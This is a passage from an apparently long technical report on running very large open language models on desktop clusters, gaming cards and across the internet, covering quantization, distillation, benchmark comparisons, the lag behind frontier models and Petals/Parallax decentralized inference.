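Alex Ziskind, who tests AI hardware, ran K3 at a much more useful speed on four Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. According to MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster*, he used an 817 GB version with all 896 experts per layer, which works out to about 2.4 bits per parameter. Six Thunderbolt 5 cables connected every machine directly to every other. The cluster processed input at 238 tokens per second and generated output at 14.7.

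Ziskind asked the model to build a web application, which took four hours. A cloud service produced a comparable result in about 15 minutes, but it used other models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, so the difference in time is not only due to hardware. The version Ziskind ran filled only about 800 GB of the cluster's 2,048 GB, so Moonshot's original 1,561 GB version could in principle have fit too, though it would have run more slowly.

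### How quantization works

To quantize a model, the software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. Here is the simplest method applied to a block of eight weights.

1. Find the largest weight, ignoring signs. In this block, it is 0.70.
2. Divide it by 7, the largest whole number the method uses at 4 bits. The result, 0.10, is the block's scale.
3. Divide every weight by the scale and round to the nearest whole number between −7 and 7. The computer stores these numbers, plus the scale.
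4. To use the weights, multiply the stored numbers by the scale again.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| −0.17 | −1.7 | −2 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| 0.53 | 5.3 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.03 |
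| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The eight weights took 128 bits at 16 bits each. They now take 32 bits, plus 16 for the scale. Real formats use larger blocks, often of 32 or 128 weights, so the scale adds half a bit per weight or less.

The average size of the error is 0.02. Each result inside the model is a sum of thousands of products, so many of these small errors cancel out. With 2 bits, the same method could store just −1, 0 and 1, and the scale would be 0.70. The weight 0.42 would become 0.70, 0.31 would become 0, and the average error would rise more than sixfold, to 0.13.

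A single large weight can also make the rest of its block much less accurate. If the −0.70 were −2.80, the scale would be 0.40 and four of the other seven weights would round to zero. Better methods reduce the loss of accuracy. GPTQ corrects for rounding errors as it goes through a layer. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most, then protects them. "Dynamic" methods give sensitive layers more bits than the rest.

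All of these methods compress a finished model. Developers can instead use quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training as they will be rounded in use, so that training can find weights that still work well after rounding. Moonshot trained K2.5 this way for 4-bit whole numbers, according to Vultr's *Kimi K2.5*. K3 uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format with finer steps for small numbers than for large ones. A Hugging Face page for compressed versions of K3 describes the model as trained natively in that format.

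The original precision of K2.5 and K3 is 4 bits. The common finding that compressing to 4 bits barely reduces quality applies to models that started at 8 or 16 bits, and Moonshot's originals already include that saving in size. AMD's 2.9-bit version of K2.5 and Ziskind's 2.4-bit version of K3 compress the models further. AMD's four desktops could not hold the original K2.5, which takes about 600 GB.

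Unsloth's guide to Kimi K3 shows how much compressed versions of that model differ from the original. The "top choice" column gives the share of positions at which the compressed model ranks the same next token first as the original does. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a sample text, so lower is better.

| Version of Kimi K3 | Size | Bits per parameter | Same top choice | Perplexity |
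|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original precision | 1,560 GB | 4.5 | 100% | 1.46 |
| Dynamic 2-bit, large | 861 GB | 2.5 | 90% | 1.74 |
| Dynamic 2-bit, small | 711 GB | 2.0 | 84% | 2.13 |
| Dynamic 1-bit, small | 594 GB | 1.7 | 79% | 2.58 |

A different top choice is often harmless, because many sentences can continue in several ways. But at 79% agreement, the compressed model's top choice differs from the original's about once every five tokens. The compression method also matters a great deal. Unsloth measured a perplexity of 55 for another group's 619 GB version, which is slightly larger than Unsloth's own smallest. These are a vendor's tests of its own product, and they do not measure how well the model solves problems.

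### Test scores with fewer bits

The best evidence on a very large model comes from *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the telecom company China Unicom. They tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model that its developers had released at 8 bits, on nine benchmarks. The table gives the scores on three of them and the weighted average for all nine, in percent.

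| Version of DeepSeek-R1 | Size | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, official service | 670 GB | 77.5 | 69.6 | 64.2 | 85.8 |
| 4-bit | 377 GB | 75.4 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 85.2 |
| Standard 3-bit | 298 GB | 72.5 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 84.3 |
| Dynamic 3-bit | 281 GB | 75.4 | 69.0 | 63.2 | 85.5 |
| Dynamic 2-bit | 212 GB | 75.8 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 85.0 |

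Even the 2-bit version lost less than one point on average. The AIME scores varied by three to six points between runs, so the differences in that column may be due to chance.

A standard 2-bit method did far worse on the related model DeepSeek-V3, reducing the model's average score from 75.5 to 68.7 and its AIME score from 38.3 to 15.4. The two 2-bit results come from different models, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to the method. But the standard 3-bit version of V3 lost only about half a point, which suggests that standard methods start to lose much more accuracy somewhere between 3 and 2 bits.

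Unsloth made the dynamic 2-bit version of R1, and AMD's copy of K2.5 has the same format name and a similar number of bits per parameter, so it may well be nearly as good as the original K2.5 on questions like these. But K2.5 started at 4 bits rather than 8, and may have less precision to spare.

### Long reasoning and agent tasks

In most of those benchmarks, the model answers one question at a time. On longer tasks, a compressed model has more chances to make mistakes, and it may also need more tokens than the original model to finish.

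Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, measured both effects in models that reason at length before answering. Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, averaged 74.8 on six reasoning benchmarks at 16 bits. Depending on the method, it averaged 74.1 to 77.3 at 4 bits and 64.4 to 74.7 at 3 bits. The reasoning grew longer in every case, by 4% to 14% with good 4-bit methods, 43% with plain rounding, and 19% to 60% with 3-bit methods. The extra tokens can cancel the gain in speed. A 4-bit version of a smaller model produced each token faster than the 16-bit version but took slightly longer to complete one benchmark.

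An earlier study, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), also found 4-bit weights almost harmless but found no increase in output length. It mostly tested distilled models, which had learned to reason from a larger model's outputs, so whether outputs get longer may depend on the model.

Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, studied what the extra text contains. When they compressed a model with just 1.5 billion parameters to 3 bits, its score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 85.6% to 47.0% and its reasoning became 4.5 times as long. In 52% of its wrong answers, the model had reached the correct solution and then abandoned it. Rounding had the largest effect at points where the original model already had high uncertainty about how to continue, and the compressed model produced words like "wait" and "alternatively" more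 often at those points. Making such words less likely shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average, usually without lowering accuracy.

Larger models are more robust to compression. A 14-billion-parameter model lost only four points with the same 3-bit method. At 2 bits, *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model had a strong tendency to loop or run out of tokens, while a 32-billion-parameter one had only a mild tendency. K2.5 is far larger than any of these, which is some reason for optimism about AMD's copy.

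For agents, which use software tools over many steps, a good final score can hide a less reliable process. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as customer-service agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits. No model's score changed significantly. But in telecom tasks, Google's Gemma-4-31B tried to use tools it did not have in 38% of its calls at 4 bits, compared with 20% at 16 bits. There was no such increase at 8 bits.

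Its score barely changed because the test allows ten failed calls per task and the agent usually recovered. When the researchers counted a task as a success only if it had at most two failed calls, the 4-bit version fell 17 points behind. Models that rarely made this mistake at full precision were mostly unaffected. A quantized agent is therefore riskier in jobs where it cannot undo a wrong action, such as sending a payment, than in those where it can try again.

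Programming tests gave similar results. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in four coding agents at 4 bits, although the largest agent's accuracy fell from 13.9% to about 11%. The smallest almost stopped solving problems on the first attempt and relied instead on running and revising its code. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared how 8-bit and 4-bit agents recover when tools fail and found no consistent advantage for either.

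### A million tokens at desktop speed

Suppose an agent has to write a million tokens, including its reasoning, to finish a large software project. The table shows how long the writing alone would take.

| Tokens per second | Comparable setup | Time for 1 million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | K2.5 on the Optane workstation | 2.9 days |
| 8.3 | K2.5 on AMD's four desktops | 33 hours |
| 20 | A trillion-parameter Kimi model on two Mac Studios | 14 hours |
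| 100 | Roughly K3 on one data-center server, single session | 2.8 hours |

On the laptop that streams K3 from its drive, the job would take 35 days. If 3-bit compression lengthened K2.5's reasoning as much as it lengthened Qwen3-30B's, AMD's cluster would need 40 to 53 hours instead of 33.

Agents also read many program files, error messages and web pages. Desktop machines are weakest at processing this input, a phase called prefill. AMD's cluster reached about 100 tokens per second with its best settings, but a prompt of 16,384 tokens took four minutes, or 69 tokens per second. If the agent reads eight tokens for each one it writes, it must read eight million tokens, which adds another 22 to 32 hours to the job. Eight data-center accelerators would read them in about four minutes at the fastest speed measured for K3.

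These figures assume the software keeps the KV cache between steps. If it lost the cache in a 100,000-token session, AMD's cluster would need at least 24 minutes to process the text again before it could generate another word.

These speeds are fast enough for an overnight or weekend job, or for a conversation with short messages. The desktop machines fall much further short in the number of jobs they can run than in speed. The eight-accelerator server that ran 48 coding sessions of K3 at once produced about as much text as 65 of AMD's clusters would.

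### Prices, supply and control

Framework launched the 128 GB version of its desktop at about $2,000 in 2025, so four cost around $8,000 at launch. Large-memory Macs cost more. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling put the 512 GB model at about $10,000 in late 2025. Ziskind's Macs cost about $16,000 each, or $64,000 for the cluster. Other options, such as larger drives, may explain part of the difference.

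Running K3 at home is a poor way to save money. Ziskind's cluster would generate about 460 million tokens a year if it ran around the clock at 14.7 tokens per second. Buying the same output from Moonshot would cost about $7,000, so the machines would take nine years to pay for themselves, ignoring electricity and input charges.

The memory shortage of 2026 also made such machines hard to get. MindStudio reports that Apple has discontinued the model Ziskind used. In a Hugging Face discussion of K3, a user said in July that 512 GB Mac Studios were no longer on sale and that four from resellers would cost more than 16 of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktops. Smaller machines are poorly suited to K3, because even its most compressed versions take 540 GB or more. The Optane build avoided the high price of new memory, but it depended on a limited stock of used parts.

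Another Hugging Face user suggests running K3 on recycled two-processor servers with 1.5 TB of memory and estimates 3 to 6 tokens per second. The estimate assumes the machine reads 25 GB per token, which covers only the routed experts. Unless the remaining 110 GB is stored on graphics cards or compressed, the limit is closer to 2 tokens per second.

The claim that desktops can run K2.5 without a data center is correct for a few sessions at a time. People who already own suitable hardware and have downloaded the weights can do this, and neither Moonshot nor a cloud company can stop them. But each of these setups has one owner at one site, who can turn it off. AMD's cluster also needs all four of its machines, so a fault in any of them stops the model. K2.5's survival as a whole depends on how many separate, complete copies can run, and in 2026 the price of memory limited how quickly that number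 could grow.

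## Models that fit on one gaming card, and how far they trail

A model with around 30 billion parameters needs far less memory than Kimi K2.5. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 16 GB, which fits on a gaming graphics card. Anyone who owns such a card can run a complete copy without help or permission.

Compression alone cannot shrink a frontier model to this size. To fit Kimi K3 into 16 GB, a developer would have to store each parameter in less than a twentieth of a bit. Developers instead train a separate, smaller model, often using the outputs of a larger one. Training with those outputs is called distillation, and the larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student.

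### How distillation works

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. Suppose a teacher model and a student model are partway through the same mathematics problem and assign these probabilities to the next token.

| Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| "so" | 60% | 30% |
| "therefore" | 30% | 30% |
| "but" | 10% | 40% |

The simplest kind of distillation trains the student only on the teacher's written answers. Where the teacher wrote "so", training raises the student's probability of "so" and lowers the probability of every other word. The answer doesn't show that "therefore" was also reasonable, so the student learns this only if other samples contain it. But this method requires only text, which any chat service provides, so developers can distill a closed model with or without its owner's consent.

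A developer who can run the teacher can also train the student on its token probabilities. Training then reduces the difference between the two lists, which developers usually measure as

D = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. In the example, D is 0.6 × ln 2 + 0.3 × ln 1 + 0.1 × ln 0.25, or about 0.28. It would be zero if the lists matched. Each position now carries information about every candidate word, so the student learns more from the same amount of text. But closed services rarely reveal the full list, and the method is harder to apply when the two models split text into different tokens.

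With either method, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. When the student later generates its own text and makes a mistake, it has to continue from a kind of text that was rare in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely.

On-policy distillation is meant to fix this by having the student write the attempts. The teacher processes each attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. The student's score for a token is ln(q ÷ p), and lower is better. If the student wrote "but", the score is ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1), or 1.39, and training makes that choice less likely. If it wrote "so", the score is −0.69, and training makes that choice more likely. The student gets this feedback on every token, including those that follow its own mistakes. But the teacher has to run throughout training.

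In Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models, an 8-billion-parameter student that had learned from a teacher's outputs scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation raised the score to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed, reached only 67.6% and took ten times as many GPU-hours.

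### DeepSeek-R1's students

The best-known case of distillation is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 samples. Around 600,000 contained step-by-step reasoning, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. DeepSeek then trained six existing open models from Alibaba and Meta on these samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

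The table shows results from DeepSeek's technical report, in percent. The last row is a model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead of distillation.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
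| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored about nine tenths as high as R1 in mathematics, with less than a twentieth of its parameters. At 4 bits, it fits on a 24 GB gaming card. The same base model scored 25 points lower in mathematics than the student when it was trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from a strong teacher than from reinforcement learning, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require larger models and more reinforcement learning.

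Later results complicate both findings. In a table of scores that Epoch AI compiled mostly from outside testers, the 32-billion-parameter student's GPQA score is nearly the same as in DeepSeek's report, but the 14-billion-parameter student's is 48%, eleven points below DeepSeek's figure. The table also includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which was trained heavily with reinforcement learning and came out six weeks after R1's students. It scored 48 on Artificial Analysis's general index, while R1's student of the same size scored 41. Reinforcement learning can evidently work well on small models too, at least with a good starting point.

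The model size needed for a given score also fell quickly. In May 2025, DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into a model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 61% on GPQA, about the same as the 32-billion-parameter distilled model from January.

### What a gaming card can run now

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, in August 2026. The company hasn't said on the model card how much it used distillation. The table compares the model's scores, as reported by Alibaba's Qwen team, with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released six months earlier.

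| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 73.0 | 63.4 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Writing whole software projects | 42.3 | 36.2 | 47.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | 42.2 | 13.3 | – |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competitive programming | 90.3 | 83.9 | 88.8 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 84.3 | 63.9 | 72.7 |
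| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 89.2 | 87.8 | 91.3 |
| HLE | Expert questions in many fields | 30.8 | 24.0 | 40.0 |

The smaller model is close to or ahead of Opus 4.6 in most rows, but falls well short on HLE, which requires a lot of specialized knowledge. That gap is plausible for a model with so few parameters to store facts in. Some of Qwen's other comparisons are less reliable. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, Qwen3.8-27B leads Opus 4.6 by eight points, but Qwen tested its own models on a corrected version of the benchmark and used the officially reported score for Opus.

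Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model 20 points on the current version of its general index, while the median for comparable models is 11. To reach that score, the model needs its full reasoning, which takes nearly 29 minutes per task at 64 tokens per second, almost twice the median time. Without reasoning, it scores 10.

At 4 bits and with a little overhead, the weights of Qwen3.8-27B take up about 14.6 GB. Only 16 of its 64 layers keep a growing KV cache, so 100,000 tokens of text add about 6.6 GB. With roughly 2 GB for the software, the total just fits on a 24 GB card. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly reports that 24 GB works and 32 GB is comfortable. An RTX 4090, a 24 GB gaming card from Nvidia, reads about 1,000 GB per second, which limits a short session to just under 70 tokens per second. Real speeds may be well below that. *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8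 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* (Tom's Hardware) reports severe bottlenecks in the software that runs the model.

A newer model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on December 4, 2026, should be several times faster. It is a mixture of experts with about 35 billion main parameters, of which it uses about 3.8 billion per token, according to *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026). At 4 bits, it reads only about 2 GB for each token. The model also has some 20 billion parameters in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. Each token needs very few of the entries, so the tables could probably stay in the computer's ordinary memory. If they had to fit on the card too, even 32 GB would barely be enough. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) that a quantized version runs smoothly on a single consumer card. In Alibaba's own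 tests, the model beat the previous generation's popular dense model on 10 of 12 core benchmarks.

Benchmark scores can make small models look more dependable than they are in daily work. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes using earlier Qwen models of these two sizes in a small software business. The graphics card, a workstation model that costs far more than a gaming card, paid for itself within two or three months. But Ellis could not trust the models to work unsupervised, because they sometimes got stuck in endless loops or made things up. These problems were worst when the models were compressed enough to fit on a consumer card. Qwen3.8-27B may be more reliable, since it came out two months later.

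### The lag on gaming cards

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long the abilities of the best models take to reach models that fit on a gaming card. It first calculated how large a model each card could hold, assuming 4-bit weights, a session of 8,000 tokens and about 2 GB of overhead. The limits were about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory.

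They then collected the scores of the best open models below these limits and of the best models overall. For each benchmark, they fitted one straight line to the small models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, then calculated the average number of months between the lines.

| Measure | What it is based on | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
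| MMLU-Pro | Questions in many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks. The three shortest lags are also not independent measurements, because the Artificial Analysis index included both GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

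Epoch AI's size limits are now too low. They set aside about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token session, but Qwen3.8-27B needs only about 0.5 GB. With a cache that small, the same calculation gives limits of nearly 40 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and about 54 billion for the RTX 5090. Agents need much longer sessions, though, and the larger caches use up some of the space saved.

The estimate of 6 to 12 months is from 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's work on the subject, has no update. A later Epoch AI study allows a rough check with scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which would fit on a 24 GB card at 4 bits, scored 144.9 in February 2026. That is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, released in February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, released in April 2025), so the small model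 was some 10 to 12 months behind. This is weak evidence, because the small model's score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151, but it gives no sign that the lag had shrunk since 2025.

### The lag of open models of any size

Larger open models, such as Kimi K3, need a server or a costly cluster of desktops, but they trail the frontier by less. The table compares estimates from 2026.

| Measure | Date | Lag behind the best closed models |
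|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | May | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Mid-2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI's general tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | May | About 8 months |
| CAISI's general tests of GLM-5.2 | July | About 6 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | October | 6 to 7 months |

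CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute. GLM-5.2 is an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found that its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its figure for 2026. The gap on the public and private benchmarks has also grown since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. But the gap in cyber tests has narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and a current lag of 4 to 7 months.

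### Why the estimates disagree

Tuning to benchmarks probably explains much of the difference between public and private tests. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can keep adjusting the model until it does well on similar questions. This helps less on unpublished questions. Developers of closed models can do the same, but the larger gap on private tests suggests that developers of open models do it more.

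Hosting errors may also explain some of the private gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and run the models through other hosting companies. If a host sets up a model slightly wrong, the model scores lower than it should.

The measured lag also depends on how "catching up" is defined. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, an open model can count as level with a closed one that scores somewhat higher. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

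The figures for public and private benchmarks come from a different method, which measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score. Suppose closed models reach 60% on a test in January and 70% in May, and no open model reaches 60% until one scores 72% in September. The lag is eight months at 60% but only four at 70%, for an average of six months. This method tends to give longer lags when open models improve in large, infrequent jumps.

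The lag also depends on the kind of task. On AISI's 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. AISI also tested it in a simulated company network, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, but Ellis's experience with small models also suggests that they fall short on long, unsupervised work.

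Distillation, which trains a new model partly on another model's answers, might also produce uneven gaps. If the other model refuses most requests for attack code, the new model will have few examples to learn from. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3 trailed American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. But the size of that gap is uncertain because CAISI estimated K3's cyber ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

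All of these estimates can miss models that a company has built but not released. If a company holds back its best model for safety or commercial reasons, the true frontier is further ahead than any public comparison indicates.

For demanding work on unfamiliar problems, the lag is probably six to ten months rather than four, because the private and longer tests are more like that work. For models that fit on a gaming card, the lag is probably about a year, possibly more, because Epoch AI's estimates for those cards relied mainly on public benchmarks.

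### What a fixed level of ability is worth

A one-year lag means that a model running on a gaming card will probably match today's best models in about a year. For some purposes, that matters more than how far it trails the frontier. Puri (2026) makes this argument about criminal and political misuse in *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organization RAND.

Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Each score was the average of six benchmarks covering reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models above a given score and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. For a score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year.

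The tenfold drop is large, but it was at a modest level of ability, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. The data are also older than the paper. Epoch AI reports that Hugging Face ended the leaderboard in February 2025, so the drop probably happened in the year or so before that.

The second part of the paper estimates the computing power needed for online harms such as disinformation campaigns, targeted scam emails, voice cloning and fake images. Puri based the scale of each campaign on a real case and divided the campaign into tasks, such as writing a post or generating a picture. He ran these tasks on an Nvidia V100, an older data-center GPU, and measured the memory bandwidth and arithmetic they used. He then compared the totals with the specifications of the V100 and the M2 Ultra, a chip in Apple's desktop computers.

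One of these chips could handle most of the estimated range for each campaign, and ten V100s would exceed even the highest estimates. The paper concludes that consumer hardware could easily run nearly all the campaigns. Puri based this conclusion on a comparison of specifications and did not run the campaigns on consumer hardware. He also acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry them out.

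The result is plausible for simple text. One campaign that Puri modeled on the Brexit referendum involved 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 50 tokens per post, 100,000 posts would take 5 million tokens, which a gaming card running at 60 tokens per second could generate in about a day. The writing may not require a frontier model. Puri cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and did as well as many larger models.

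Puri also found that ordinary business and academic uses of AI, such as protein research, need more computing power than any of the campaigns. A hardware limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore block much legitimate work.

The lag matters more for tasks whose difficulty depends on which models other people have. For example, a gaming-card model that finds software flaws is much less useful to an attacker if defenders used a better model to fix those flaws months earlier. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

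According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can handle has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail by about the same amount of time. Open models can therefore handle tasks about half as long as frontier models can. If the same rate applied to a model on a gaming card that was 12 months behind, it could handle tasks about a quarter as long, or roughly 40 minutes when the frontier reached three hours.

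A group that loses access to data centers could keep useful AI running on gaming cards, and that AI would improve as long as developers kept releasing better small models. But the group would stay about a year behind its competitors, and even if that lag never grew, it would still be able to do much less than they could.

### Is a distilled model still the same model?

DeepSeek made R1's 32-billion-parameter student by adjusting the weights of an Alibaba model until it wrote more like R1, so the student contains none of R1's weights. A quantized copy, by contrast, keeps the original model's weights in rounded form.

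A good student is arguably a continuation of its teacher. Someone who used R1 only for school mathematics might hardly notice a switch to the student, whose style of reasoning comes from R1. If a model is defined by what it does, a student that did the same things would be the same model for practical purposes.

Students only partly match their teachers. Even R1's best students scored about 6 to 10 points below it on each of the three benchmarks above. A small model can also store far fewer facts, and on subjects that the training samples did not cover, it may behave more like the model it started from. If a company or government shut down every copy of a closed frontier model, its students could keep running as weaker successors, but nobody could reconstruct the original from them.

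Distillation also requires a stronger teacher model that already exists, and running that teacher takes substantial hardware. If R1's 800,000 samples averaged 4,000 tokens, they would total 3.2 billion tokens. The eight-accelerator server that ran Kimi K3 at 541 tokens per second would need 68 days to generate that many. AMD's four linked desktops, which ran Kimi K2.5 at 8.3 tokens per second, would need about 12 years.

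The owner of a strong teacher can also keep it private. Faisal reports that Alibaba has published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B but offers Qwen4-Max, the largest model in the family, only through its own cloud service. Outsiders can collect Qwen4-Max's written answers as long as Alibaba sells access, but they cannot run the model themselves to grade a student's attempts. If Alibaba closed the service, models already distilled from Qwen4-Max would keep working, but anyone who wanted to distill a better one would need another teacher.

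## Parallax and BloomBee, which split one model across the internet

A single gaming card can hold a weaker successor to a frontier model but not the frontier model itself. Enough cards together have the memory for the frontier model, and several programs let the cards' owners divide a model's layers among their machines and run it over ordinary internet connections. This is called decentralized inference.

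Petals, from 2022, was the first well-known program of this kind. *Petals* (2022) describes a procedure that later systems have largely kept:

1. Each volunteer's machine, called a server, holds a run of consecutive layers.
2. The user's computer finds a chain of servers that together hold every layer.
3. It sends the first server the numbers that represent the newest token. Each server runs its layers and passes the result to the next.
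4. The last server returns its result to the user's computer, which picks the next token and starts the chain again.

Each server keeps the KV cache for its own layers, so only the newest token has to travel.

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes running BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 servers in Europe and North America. The servers belonged to individuals and university labs, and some had modest gaming GPUs. Together, the servers produced about 0.8 tokens per second. A single GPU that fetched BLOOM's weights from main memory could have produced at most 0.18.

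### Why delay sets the speed

Consider Kimi K2.6, which represents each token as 7,168 numbers between layers, according to Vultr. This count is the model's width. Suppose eight machines each hold an eighth of the layers, and every message between two machines takes 50 milliseconds to arrive. A token needs eight trips, including the one back to the first machine:

8 × 0.05 s = 0.4 s per token, or 2.5 tokens per second

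One session cannot run faster than this, however fast the processors are.

Bandwidth hardly matters here because a token takes up about 14 KB (7,168 numbers of 16 bits each), which a 100 Mbit/s connection sends in about one millisecond.

Borzunov and colleagues' tests fit this arithmetic. They ran BLOOM on three servers with A100 data-center GPUs and simulated different networks. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s lowered the speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens per second. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 lowered it further, to 1.23. The longer delay added 0.21 seconds per token, close to the 0.2 seconds that four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds would take.

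When the model reads a long text, however, all of the text's tokens have to cross every link. For 100,000 tokens, that is 1.4 GB per link, or about two minutes at 100 Mbit/s. If the software sends the text in pieces, the later machines can start early and the total stays close to two minutes. If each machine waits for the whole text, the seven transfers take more than 13 minutes.

Eight machines is also optimistic. Kimi K2.5's original weights take up about 600 GB, so each machine would need to hold 75 GB. With 24 GB gaming cards, the chain would need at least 25 machines, and the ceiling would fall to 0.8 tokens per second. Kimi K3 would need at least 49 cards with 32 GB each, which would lower the ceiling to 0.4 tokens per second.

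### How Parallax assigns layers and routes requests

In Petals, each server chooses its own layers, without an overall plan. Parallax, a program from the company Gradient, replaces this with a two-phase scheduler (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, *PARALLAX*, 2025).

The first phase decides which machine holds which layers. The scheduler keeps each copy of the model within one region and uses as few machines per copy as it can, because every extra machine adds a delay. But more copies can serve more users. For each possible number of copies k, the scheduler finds the arrangement with the fewest machines and gives it a score:

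Z = k^α ÷ (T + m × t)

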